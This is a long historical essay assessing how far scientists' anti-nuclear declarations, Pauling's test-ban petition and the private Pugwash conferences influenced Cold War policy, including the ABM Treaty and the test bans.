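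In May 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate who had signed the Manifesto, drafted a petition with two colleagues for an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. They argued that every test spread more radioactive material over the world and harmed people's health. They also thought that an agreement was feasible while only three countries had the weapons, and that it could be a first step towards wider disarmament.

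About 2,000 American scientists signed Pauling's petition within weeks, and he then opened it to scientists abroad. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a list of 9,235 names, which later grew to more than 11,000.

| Declaration | Signatories | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Russell-Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | 11, including Western Communists and one scientist from Poland | Governments should acknowledge that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and settle disputes peacefully |
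| Mainau Declaration, July 1955 | 18 Nobel laureates, later 52 | All nations should renounce force as a last resort |
| Pauling's petition, 1957–58 | 9,235 scientists by January 1958, later more than 11,000 | An international agreement to stop nuclear tests now |

In 1957 Pauling also predicted that the nuclear tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects, according to Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. Such estimates assumed that radiation does harm in proportion to the dose, even at very low doses, which other scientists disputed. The estimates were still politically useful because they described damage from peacetime tests, which governments could stop, whereas the Manifesto warned of a war that might never happen.

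### Wittner's argument

The historian Lawrence Wittner has argued that such warnings moved governments. In *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*, published by History News Network, he describes the Manifesto's influence on policy as largely indirect. Scientists warned the public, and citizens formed movements against the bomb. Leaders who would have preferred to keep testing made concessions because protests and opinion polls worried them.

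Wittner credits pressure from movements in several countries with the testing moratorium and the 1963 treaty. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in the United States in November 1957, and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament followed, with Russell as its first president. West Germany and Japan also had movements. Wittner attributes the treaty's limited results to a decline in public pressure. Once tests had moved underground, people worried less about fallout and pushed less for an end to all testing. He thinks the same thing has happened in recent years, as movements against nuclear weapons have weakened and the arms race has revived.

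The best evidence for this view is what officials said in private. In June 1957 Eisenhower met leading scientists from the American weapons programme, who wanted to keep testing to develop a bomb with little fallout. He told them that the country was "up against an extremely difficult world opinion situation" and could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Dulles warned him that the "slight military gains" from further tests would not be worth the political losses.

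Both men spoke before the United States stopped testing, and neither was trying to please a crowd. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs had weighed the same considerations and decided in favour of testing. Testing had since become more politically damaging, and both men said public opinion was the reason.

Opinion polls fit this account, though Americans supported a mutual halt to testing rather than a unilateral one. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 1957, 63% said the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs if all other nations, including the Soviet Union, did so too. Eisenhower spoke of world opinion, so he was probably thinking at least as much of allies and neutral countries as of American voters.

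By the end of 1957, though, SANE was only weeks old and public pressure had not stopped the tests. About twice as many took place in 1958. The evidence through 1957 shows that leaders felt the pressure, but not that they had given way to it.

The link between the declarations and the movements is weaker still. Wittner's evidence for it is mostly that people organised after scientists signed. Japan's movement, the largest, had begun more than a year before the Manifesto, in response to contaminated fish. SANE was formed more than two years after the Manifesto, and the tests had been in the news throughout that time. Wittner also names the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov among those who took action after the Manifesto, but Sakharov was then helping to build a Soviet hydrogen bomb, which was ready for testing that November. He began to object to nuclear tests a couple of years later.

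In 1950, five years before the manifesto, the World Peace Council, a Communist-led organisation under Joliot-Curie, launched the Stockholm Appeal for a complete ban on nuclear weapons. It claimed hundreds of millions of signatures, and more than a million people signed in Britain alone. Despite the signatures, Western governments treated it as Soviet propaganda and kept building bombs. As Bone notes, even Wittner concedes that the movements of those early years were at most a brake on the arms race, although an important one.

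Pauling's petition is more likely than the Manifesto to have influenced governments. It dealt with the harm that people were already worried about, and it asked for something governments could grant. It also appeared when officials were discussing a halt to testing, and the US government later thought it worth pressuring Pauling.

Wittner sees a more direct influence from the Manifesto thirty years later. It had urged people "to think in a new way", and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called his foreign policy "new thinking". Gorbachev's adviser Georgi Arbatov said that major ideas behind this policy originated outside the Soviet Union, with Einstein and Russell. Arbatov was well placed to know, so his statement is evidence of intellectual influence. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want to end the arms race, including its cost, and may have found in the Manifesto a good way to express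 what he already wanted to do.

### What political statements do to trust in scientists

Wittner's argument requires that at least some people believe scientists who take a public stand. Nobody tested this in 1955, but researchers have since run experiments on it.

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023), in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Zhang told a randomly chosen group about the endorsement and gave the rest unrelated information about the journal. Both groups then said how much they trusted *Nature* and scientists in general, and could ask to see the journal's articles on vaccines.

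Learning of the endorsement greatly reduced trust in *Nature* among Donald Trump's supporters. They also requested substantially fewer of its articles and trusted scientists in general less. Biden's supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but most of the effects on them were too small to distinguish from chance. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

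Scientists can make some political statements without losing credibility. Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. Some statements only gave information, while others urged action or recommended a policy. The scientist's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. It did not fall when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, so recommending a specific policy was not enough to damage it.

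The Manifesto was less partisan than *Nature*'s editorial. It backed no candidate, and Russell tried to write nothing that would appeal to only one side. Its signatories should therefore have lost less trust, but readers also judge a statement by who signs it. In 1955 many Westerners distrusted anything that Communists supported, much as Trump's supporters distrusted a journal that had backed his opponent. Even Hahn and Urey, scientists who understood the danger, reacted this way.

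The experiments also leave out some of what mattered in the 1950s. They measure Americans' immediate reactions to a single message, whereas the public then heard warnings from several countries for years, alongside news of radioactive rain. And they measure average trust, although a protest movement does not need most people to trust it. A petition that annoyed many readers but led a few thousand to organise could look like a failure in a survey and still get the attention of a government worried about protest.

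## Private talks between scientists: the Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto but relied on private meetings instead of a public appeal. Scientists from rival states talked there and then told officials at home what they had learned. Unofficial discussions like these, between well-connected people from rival states, are now called Track II talks. Americans and Chinese have also held them about AI.

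The best case for their influence is the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. American scientists almost certainly changed the mind of at least one important Soviet colleague on this subject. It is much less certain that this changed Soviet policy.

### Who came and who paid

The first conference took place in July 1957 in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Four of the 22 scientists there came from the Soviet Union. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) explains that Pugwash had no formal members. A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on the recommendation of people who had already attended, and one invitation did not guarantee another. By 1967, about 430 scientists had been to at least one conference. The organisers were openly elitist because they wanted people whom governments would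 listen to.

For the same reason, they tried to include Western scientists from both left and right, some of them with government connections. They also used the word "peace" carefully, because many people in the West associated it with Soviet propaganda. Russell had lost several signatories because of the same suspicion.

Participants spoke mostly off the record. Joseph Rotblat, the secretary general until 1973, said they came "representing nobody but ourselves". This made it safer to try out ideas. An American diplomat who asked whether Moscow might give up missile defences would have revealed something about American policy just by asking. A physicist could ask out of private interest, and both governments could later disown the conversation. According to the American physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, government agencies were often reluctant to explore new ideas themselves,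 and some officials saw independent scientists as scouts.

Participants never fully escaped their national loyalties, and KGB officers accompanied the Soviet scientists. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that some Americans kept in close touch with the White House, which made foreign colleagues take them more seriously. These ties limited what participants could say, but Pugwash depended on them because it had no formal procedure for reporting back to governments.

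Pugwash sometimes addressed the public. In 1958 it published the Vienna Declaration, six pages on the arms race, the hazards of nuclear tests and the responsibilities of scientists. But the organisers put most of their effort into private discussions.

Private donors provided most of the money. The founders wrote to wealthy people in several countries and got mainly refusals and small contributions, until Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman with a lodge in Pugwash, offered to pay for the first conference. Eaton was an awkward sponsor because he was friendly with Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and wanted to speak at the conferences. Pugwash eventually stopped taking his money and struggled to replace it. These details come from *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), which summarises a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson.

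The sums were small. The American group thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, but it usually made do with about half that. The Ford Foundation began to give substantial help in 1965 and 1966. Foundations still support the work. The MacArthur Foundation's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists nine grants between 1991 and 2005, totalling $2.875 million, and Carnegie Corporation's *US Pugwash* (2025) announces a two-year grant made that December.

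### Why a defence can make both sides less safe

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming missiles. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, an interview by Metta Spencer, Rotblat recalled that Soviet officials had seen such defences as almost a moral issue, because they wanted to protect their people. The American scientists at Pugwash thought that defences would encourage both sides to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to shoot first.

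Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The victim could still fire back with 200. If 200 warheads are enough to ruin any country, neither side gains by attacking.

Now suppose that each side installs 200 interceptors, and that every interceptor stops one warhead.

| Warheads that land on a country | Neither side has defences | Both sides have 200 interceptors |
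|---|---|---|
| if it strikes first | 200 | 0 |
| if it waits and its rival strikes first | 1,000 | 800 |

The interceptors do little for a country that waits to be attacked, since 800 warheads still get through, but they stop all of the weakened retaliation against a country that strikes first. Defences might therefore let an attacker escape unharmed when it would otherwise be ruined along with its victim. In a crisis, each government would know this and know that its rival knew it too, so each would have a reason to attack first.

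Defences also give both sides a reason to build more warheads. A country that expects only a fifth of its warheads to survive a surprise attack needs 1,000 to land 200 in return. If its opponent has 200 interceptors, and each stops one warhead, it needs 2,000. So if both sides have 200 interceptors, each builds another 1,000 warheads, and both end up as vulnerable as before. Decoys can have the same effect as extra warheads and may cost less.

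Real interceptors were never this reliable, but military planners tend to assume the worst about a rival's new weapon. Von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, gives the main historical example. The Soviet Union began deploying interceptors around Moscow in 1962–63 and built 64 of them. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its forces. The United States may have had other reasons for wanting so many, but the episode fits the theory well.

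This argument treats each country's ability to destroy the other as worth protecting. That is a long way from the Manifesto, and not everyone at Pugwash liked it. Evangelista and colleagues note that in the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point, while the Japanese wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Hideki Yukawa's Kyoto Conference had rejected deterrence in 1962. Ruth Adams, who helped organise the first Pugwash conference, told Spencer (1996), in *The impact of Pugwash*, that arms control was a way of making nuclear weapons "more acceptable because they could be controlled a bit". By giving up the larger demand, the Pugwash scientists had found something governments might agree to.

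### Changing Soviet scientists' minds

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, made the fullest case for Pugwash's influence in a 1999 book, *Unarmed Forces*. In his account, American scientists worked out the argument against missile defences and persuaded their Soviet colleagues. Those colleagues then told Soviet leaders, who accepted limits in 1972. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, calls the argument powerful. But the evidence is much better for the first of these steps than for the last.

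The argument clearly came from the United States. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023), a set of slides, lists the participants in an arms control seminar that Harvard and MIT held around 1960. They included the chemist Paul Doty, the economist Thomas Schelling, and several people who served in government, among them McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. The Americans had already formed their ideas about missile defence when they took them to Pugwash, which helped to spread them.

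There is also good evidence that the Americans persuaded Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group and was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. According to British Pugwash, he later recorded that he had privately come to the opposite view at a Pugwash meeting that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after thought that informal conversations in between had persuaded him.

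Rotblat told the story somewhat differently in 1994. He thought the meeting in India had been in 1965 and that Millionshchikov gave way only after they met again in Venice the following year, but after thirty years he had probably got the dates wrong. Rotblat also remembered that Millionshchikov kept asking for more detail about how defences would affect the arms race. He concluded that Millionshchikov was already arguing the American case in Moscow and wanted answers to the generals' objections. This is plausible, but Rotblat was not at the meetings in Moscow.

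Much of the persuasion took place in a smaller body that grew out of Pugwash, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. It existed from 1961 to 1975, with Doty and Millionshchikov as chairmen, and met after the Pugwash conferences. The same Americans and Russians could return to a subject until they understood each other's objections, which a large international conference left little time for. The smaller group also suited a question that mainly concerned two countries. American officials did not always welcome such contacts, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the US arms control agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's auspices.

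In 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2021), Doty called deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but said that it had worked. The Soviet participants had not accepted this reasoning at first, and their armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. The worry that a defence might reward striking first would have seemed strange to people used to that strategy.

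Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose missile defences by thinking independently and reading American publications, so others might have changed their minds without the conferences. But American articles mostly discussed what was good for the United States. At Pugwash, Soviet scientists could ask people they had come to trust why limits would be good for the Soviet Union. The conferences probably changed more minds, and sooner, than reading alone would have.

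### What reached Soviet leaders

The Soviet scientists were in a good position to pass the argument on. Millionshchikov held high office in the Academy and, by Rotblat's account, presided over a parliament. Lev Artsimovich, another early participant who came to oppose missile defences, headed the Soviet fusion programme and was known for being outspoken. According to Evangelista's slides, respect for scientists gave them privileged access in the Soviet Union, while in the United States they had to compete with other groups.

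In a dictatorship, an adviser may need to persuade only a few people. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, supporters of disarmament could speak more freely but had less success getting their policies adopted. Some of the conditions that made private advice effective in Moscow therefore also made public protest dangerous.

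Good access doesn't prove that the scientists used it, though, and there is very little direct evidence that they urged Soviet leaders to limit missile defences. According to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Advice on nuclear weapons was secret, and scientists may have given much of it in conversation, so the gap in the record is only weak evidence against their influence. Still, the most important step in the argument rests largely on inference.

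Von Hippel is more confident. In 1989 he wrote that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had "helped bring their government around" after talks with Americans in 1964. His source, cited in the references to Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*, is a footnote in a 1984 book chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat. Garthoff knew the subject well, but he wrote before the Soviet archives opened.

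Soviet leaders did at least hear about some of the discussions. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* describes a 1967 Pugwash conference at which a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group.

In a conversation in August 1967, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said that diplomats found it hard to argue about missile defence because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that a diplomat could not dispute (National Security Archive, 1967). The American who recorded the conversation took these opponents to be the Soviet military and understood that there had been a long debate in Moscow. Dobrynin did not mention Pugwash, but Soviet supporters of an agreement evidently needed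 people who could answer the military on technical questions, and Millionshchikov and Artsimovich could do that.

A meeting earlier that summer is evidence on the other side. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused". About three years earlier, Millionshchikov had changed his mind, and Kosygin was one of the leaders he would have needed to convince. Either the argument had not reached Kosygin or it had not persuaded him, unless he was hiding his real view to help him bargain.

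Millionshchikov first publicly opposed missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Sochi in 1969, a month before official arms talks began in Helsinki. His government had already decided to negotiate, so the speech is poor evidence that he was leading Soviet policy, although he may have been pressing the same view in private for years.

### Why Moscow agreed

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, one around its capital and one near a base for long-range missiles. A 1974 agreement reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

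Soviet officials adopted the American argument in public and in private talks with the Americans, so by then they certainly understood it. But they may not have believed it, since repeating it was also a convenient way to show that they were ready to make a deal.

Soviet leaders could also have learned the argument from American officials. Johnson had been pressing for negotiations before Glassboro. Benjamin Read's summary, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, shows Johnson complaining to Kosygin that nothing had happened since Moscow agreed to talks three months earlier. In September 1967 McNamara made the case in public. University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes him as saying that a heavy American defence would give the Soviets a strong motive to build more offensive weapons. Soviet leaders had reason to distrust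 an American defence secretary on this subject and may have listened more readily to their own scientists. But the officials had certainly put the argument to them directly, and there is no comparable record of the scientists doing so.

Soviet leaders also had reasons to sign that did not depend on the argument. Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, partly to improve relations with Washington. The arms race was expensive, and some of the Soviet Union's own missile defence projects had failed. If the leaders had concluded that no effective defence was possible, they had almost nothing to lose by giving it up.

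Rani Martin, who reassessed Evangelista's evidence in 2022, thought that the desire for an agreement would not have been enough if Soviet leaders had still expected their defences to work. The outcome therefore depends on what their technical advisers were telling them, which is unclear from the evidence. Martin found two readings about equally likely. Either the leaders had already lost hope in the technology and would have accepted limits anyway, or, as Evangelista argues, they were still optimistic and needed the scientists' argument to change their minds.

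Even if Evangelista is right about the technology, Pugwash may not have been necessary, because American officials were making the same argument. So Martin estimates that the chance the treaty depended on Pugwash is probably somewhat below half. That would still be a remarkable result for a few meetings a year on a small budget. Martin concluded that the case was a big success for Track II talks, but acknowledged that the scientists had supported a policy their leaders already had other reasons to like.

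The treaty may also have mattered less than its reputation suggests. In the years after 1972, neither side was planning a defence that could stop a full-scale attack, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly. Martin thinks the treaty had little direct effect on the arms race and that its main benefit was better relations between the two governments, which made later negotiations easier.

A researcher on the history of arms control objected that Martin might have chosen the case because it was a success. Studying only the most famous example of Track II talks teaches us little about how often such talks fail. Martin replied that the aim was to find out how much the best talks could achieve, rather than typical ones. That is reasonable if a few large successes account for most of the good such talks do. But it means the ABM case can't show that other private meetings would be likely to work,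 especially if the participants had worse access to their leaders.

On the American side, the public was much more important. In 1967, after Republicans attacked him over a supposed "gap" in missile defence, Johnson approved a national system. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents objected. Von Hippel thinks Congress began to listen to scientists who criticised the system only after the public became involved. President Richard Nixon then traded away the American system for limits on the Soviet one. If von Hippel is right, private persuasion in Moscow and public protest in America both contributed to the treaty.

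### What the tributes are worth

Historians associate the Pugwash conferences particularly with the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty, according to a literature review by Rubinson that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported through the Urban Institute. The review cites people closely involved in both negotiations who credited Pugwash directly. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy thought the review made a "fairly strong case" for Pugwash's influence, but noted that it surveyed existing work and was not a detailed case study.

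Negotiators' testimony is more valuable than the organisation's own publicity, because negotiators knew what happened in the talks and had less reason to promote Pugwash. Yet the literature under review was small. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, call *Unarmed Forces* the only in-depth study to place the Soviet group in international politics. Several other accounts are by participants or people close to them, so when several authors credit Pugwash with the ABM Treaty, they may be relying on the same few recollections. Kraft and colleagues more cautiously claim that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

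In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a report to the Academy's governing body that listed six agreements he thought had come from Pugwash proposals: the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty, the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed. He wrote that the meetings were valuable because well-informed participants "can unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems".

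The report is a private document from the period, and Millionshchikov had taken part in the talks and knew the Soviet system from the inside. But Evangelista, who found it in the archives, explains that he was trying to justify continued government support, so he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. His list includes nearly every major arms control agreement of the previous decade, and he can hardly have expected readers to believe that Pugwash was decisive in all of them. The report is good evidence of how he thought Pugwash worked and what he believed would impress the Academy, but much weaker evidence that any particular treaty depended on the conferences.

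Mikhail Gorbachev gave the most famous tribute. According to Rubinson's review, he told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. He was thinking especially of two of his own advisers, Georgi Arbatov and the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had both attended Pugwash conferences. Gorbachev knew his own reasons better than anyone else could, but a leader speaking to the head of an organisation is likely to be generous about it. He also came to power thirteen years after the ABM Treaty, so his account of his own thinking doesn't show what persuaded Brezhnev to sign it.

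Claims about Pugwash have also become more confident in the retelling. In the transcript of the 1994 interview, Rotblat says he believes the discussions influenced Yuri Andropov, Gorbachev's patron and the Soviet leader two before him, but adds, "I haven't got definite evidence". The version Spencer published in a magazine in 1996 leaves out this caveat, and in it Rotblat says "we know" of the influence from conversations with Arbatov and others.

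The contacts are better documented for the 1980s. In a series of Pugwash workshops, Western European researchers developed the idea of "non-offensive defence", which meant getting rid of weapons suited to attack, such as tanks, before others. They presented it to Gorbachev's advisers in Moscow in February 1987, and three of the researchers and von Hippel then accepted an invitation to write to Gorbachev about it. In late 1988 Gorbachev decided to withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and another 5,000 from the western Soviet Union. Von Hippel thinks the researchers' ideas probably contributed to this decision. But Spencer, who had interviewed many of the Russians involved, told Rotblat in 1994 that none of them had confirmed getting such ideas from the West.

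## The case that governments acted for their own reasons

Leonid Brezhnev had reasons to limit missile defences, and Mikhail Gorbachev had reasons to withdraw tanks, whatever their scientists told them. Leaders seem to have had reasons of their own in most of the successes that people credit to scientists, so a sceptic can explain nearly all of them without giving the scientists much influence. On this view, leaders took advice that supported what they already wanted, and otherwise ignored the scientists or kept them quiet.

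### Keeping scientists useful and quiet

The historian Paul Rubinson has made this case in detail for the United States. His doctoral dissertation, *Containing science*, argues that officials adapted their methods to the kind of opposition they faced. They might question the loyalty of scientists who gave moral reasons for disarmament, but they answered technical reasons by promoting the equally technical objections of scientists who favoured nuclear weapons. Sometimes the government took over its critics' arguments. Rubinson describes the outcome as the "consistent defeat of scientists' dissent".

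The government needed physicists, so it couldn't simply get rid of its critics. Rubinson (2016) argues in *Redefining Science* that it wanted to keep scientists' cooperation while limiting their dissent. It treated science as strictly technical work that served national security, and dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional". Many scientists who wanted arms control then restricted themselves to technical arguments.

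Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, fits this pattern. In *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he called the moral question the most important one. He thought that Americans objected to the Soviet Union mainly because of its methods, so they would invalidate their own cause by using a weapon of mass slaughter. When he and Richard Garwin attacked the planned American missile defence system in *Scientific American* in 1968, they wrote mostly about decoys and radar. According to von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), their article made the issue accessible to members of Congress. Bethe may have found that technical arguments worked better than moral ones.

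"Consistent defeat" is too strong, though, because scientists did beat the War Department over the control of atomic research. In 1945 the department drafted a bill that younger scientists from the bomb project feared would put even university physics under military secrecy. They opened a small office in Washington and lobbied against it, although Robert Oppenheimer and other senior scientists had urged Congress to pass it quickly. Von Hippel recounts that the bill had stalled by the end of the year. Congress eventually put atomic energy under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, though Rubinson notes that its civilians could be as militaristic as anyone else in the national security state. Politicians and journalists had been eager to hear from the scientists during the campaign, but the scientists' influence faded as the public lost interest.

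### Warnings that failed

The first warnings about the bomb were private. In the summer of 1944 Niels Bohr met Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and proposed an international agreement to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested in talking to Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report. Their chairman, James Franck, had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. The others included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who later helped organise Pugwash. The signatories argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable, and asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United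 Nations instead.

The Franck Report went to a committee under the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, which asked Oppenheimer and three other scientists whether any demonstration of the bomb could be as effective as an attack in making Japan surrender. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". As von Hippel points out, this question left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack, which was the Franck group's main worry. The government consulted scientists, but it chose which ones and what to ask them.

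Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago then signed a petition he had written to President Harry Truman, dated 17 July 1945. They asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held on to the petition until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bomb had been given. There is no sign that Truman saw it before Hiroshima. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the bombing, the army classified it.

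On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. On 4 February twelve physicists, including Bethe, Victor Weisskopf and Frederick Seitz, issued a public statement at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York. They wrote that "no nation has the right to use such a bomb" and asked the government to promise never to use it first, but they didn't ask Truman to reverse his decision. Truman made no such promise, and the United States kept the option of using nuclear weapons first throughout the Cold War.

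The two warnings of 1945 are poor evidence about open declarations, because the public could not read them. They do suggest that private advice has little effect, at least in wartime and when officials have nearly made up their minds. The statement of 1950 is a better test, but it came after Truman's main decision on the hydrogen bomb. A sceptic can reply that the physicists were late because the government had kept the debate secret. Truman's advisers had been arguing about the bomb since October 1949, when a committee under Oppenheimer unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build it. But Truman overruled some of the best-placed scientists in the country, so earlier public criticism might not have stopped him either.

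Andrei Sakharov had a similar experience in the Soviet Union. In 1961, at a meeting with the leaders of the nuclear programme, he told Nikita Khrushchev that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Two years later Khrushchev agreed to a test ban. Sakharov's objections to testing hadn't changed, which suggests that something else moved Khrushchev.

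### Briefing and steering Pugwash

Pugwash scientists in the United States had the most influence under President John F. Kennedy, who made one of them, Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. In a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), Rubinson shows how their standing fell under Lyndon Johnson. In September 1964 Wiesner and Paul Doty cabled the White House from a conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, to ask for the usual presidential greeting. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused, saying that Pugwash could do without the "banality" of another official blessing.

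A State Department official had given Bundy a more political reason, that a message might hurt Johnson in an election year because congressmen had criticised "Pugwashery". The best-known critic was Senator Thomas Dodd, whose subcommittee had published a report in 1961 portraying the American participants as dupes of Soviet propaganda. Rubinson finds little evidence that Johnson risked a serious attack over Pugwash, but Johnson once said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism. Johnson also disliked getting foreign policy advice from scientists, many of whom opposed the Vietnam War.

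Johnson acted for his own reasons, but these concerned votes and had little to do with national security. If leaders' own reasons include fear of voters, the sceptical view overlaps with the view that public opinion moves governments. Dodd could reach Johnson through public opinion, as opponents of testing had reached Eisenhower.

Officials also tried to influence what the scientists said. In September 1963 the British Foreign Office asked who the American delegates to the Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik were, and whether Washington intended to plant official views there. American officials were relaxed about the meeting but hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for "non-controversial subjects" such as development in poor countries. Only a month earlier, the Kennedy administration had signed the test ban that Pugwash had long supported.

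By 1965 the State Department was sending no official representative to Pugwash, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions" of an unsatisfactory meeting, but it did "discreetly" brief the American participants. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg thought this kind of relationship made Pugwash useful, because officials could use the meetings to sound out ideas that were not yet policy.

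The British government helped fund Pugwash. A 1968 note, catalogued in the Zuckerman Archive as *Pugwash, 5/3/68*, records that the Foreign Office provided two sums of £500 in 1962 through John Cockcroft, who had once talked Joseph Rotblat out of publishing his findings on the Bravo test. Press (1968), in *Minute, R. Press to SZ, 29/4/68*, confirms that £1,000 went to the 1962 conference and explains that the government never made such contributions directly. Britain also had an older way of restraining its scientists. Rotblat recalled that once the government had decided to build a bomb, vice-presidents of the Atomic Scientists' Association with close ties to the establishment virtually vetoed any antinuclear statement by the group.

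Communist governments controlled their delegates much more tightly. Kraft and colleagues report that officials in China and Czechoslovakia vetted delegates, gave them specific instructions and goals, and questioned them when they came home.

In the United States these efforts only partly succeeded. At Karlovy Vary in 1964, a Pugwash working group opposed an American plan for a NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador, complained that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies. Bernard Feld, who led the American Pugwash group, called the complaint unfair, but he admitted that at the next conference, in Venice, he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual. Pugwash went on criticising American policy in Vietnam, and the White House continued to ignore it. When it emerged in 1967 that the CIA had secretly funded many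 private organisations, Feld was sure that Pugwash was not among them, and joked that the agency must have thought it "either too unreliable or too ineffectual for support".

A government that steers its delegates can also be influenced by them, because when it questions them on their return, it hears what the foreign scientists said. If Mikhail Millionshchikov carried the American argument about missile defence back to Moscow, he did so through a system of briefing and questioning like this. Briefings show that officials wanted to use Pugwash, but not whether they learned anything from it.

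### Do governments punish what does not affect them?

Some scientists faced serious consequences for their opposition. In April 1950 the French government dismissed Frédéric Joliot-Curie as head of its atomic energy commission. He had recently launched the Stockholm Appeal against the bomb, and that month he told a Communist Party congress that progressive scientists would never give any of their knowledge for a war against the Soviet Union.

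The US Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954 after a long hearing, ending his career as a government adviser. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of several grievances behind the case. Rubinson also describes personal enmity, especially that of Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, whom Oppenheimer had ridiculed in front of Congress in 1949. For other scientists the verdict was an ultimatum about the kind of advice they could give. A new group of advisers soon emerged who were willing to keep their moral objections to themselves, although some people had predicted that scientists would break with the government.

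Linus Pauling had no government post to lose, but the State Department refused or restricted his passport several times between 1952 and 1954. It relented when he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 1960 Senator Dodd's subcommittee summoned him and demanded the names of the people who had helped collect signatures for his petition against nuclear tests. Pauling refused because he thought they would suffer if he named them, and the senators eventually dropped the demand.

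Governments often punish people who have no influence, so the punishment of these scientists does not show that they were having an effect. Thousands of people lost their jobs in the American loyalty investigations of those years, and most of them had no say in any important policy. Punishment can please voters or settle a private score, and the government may lose very little by it.

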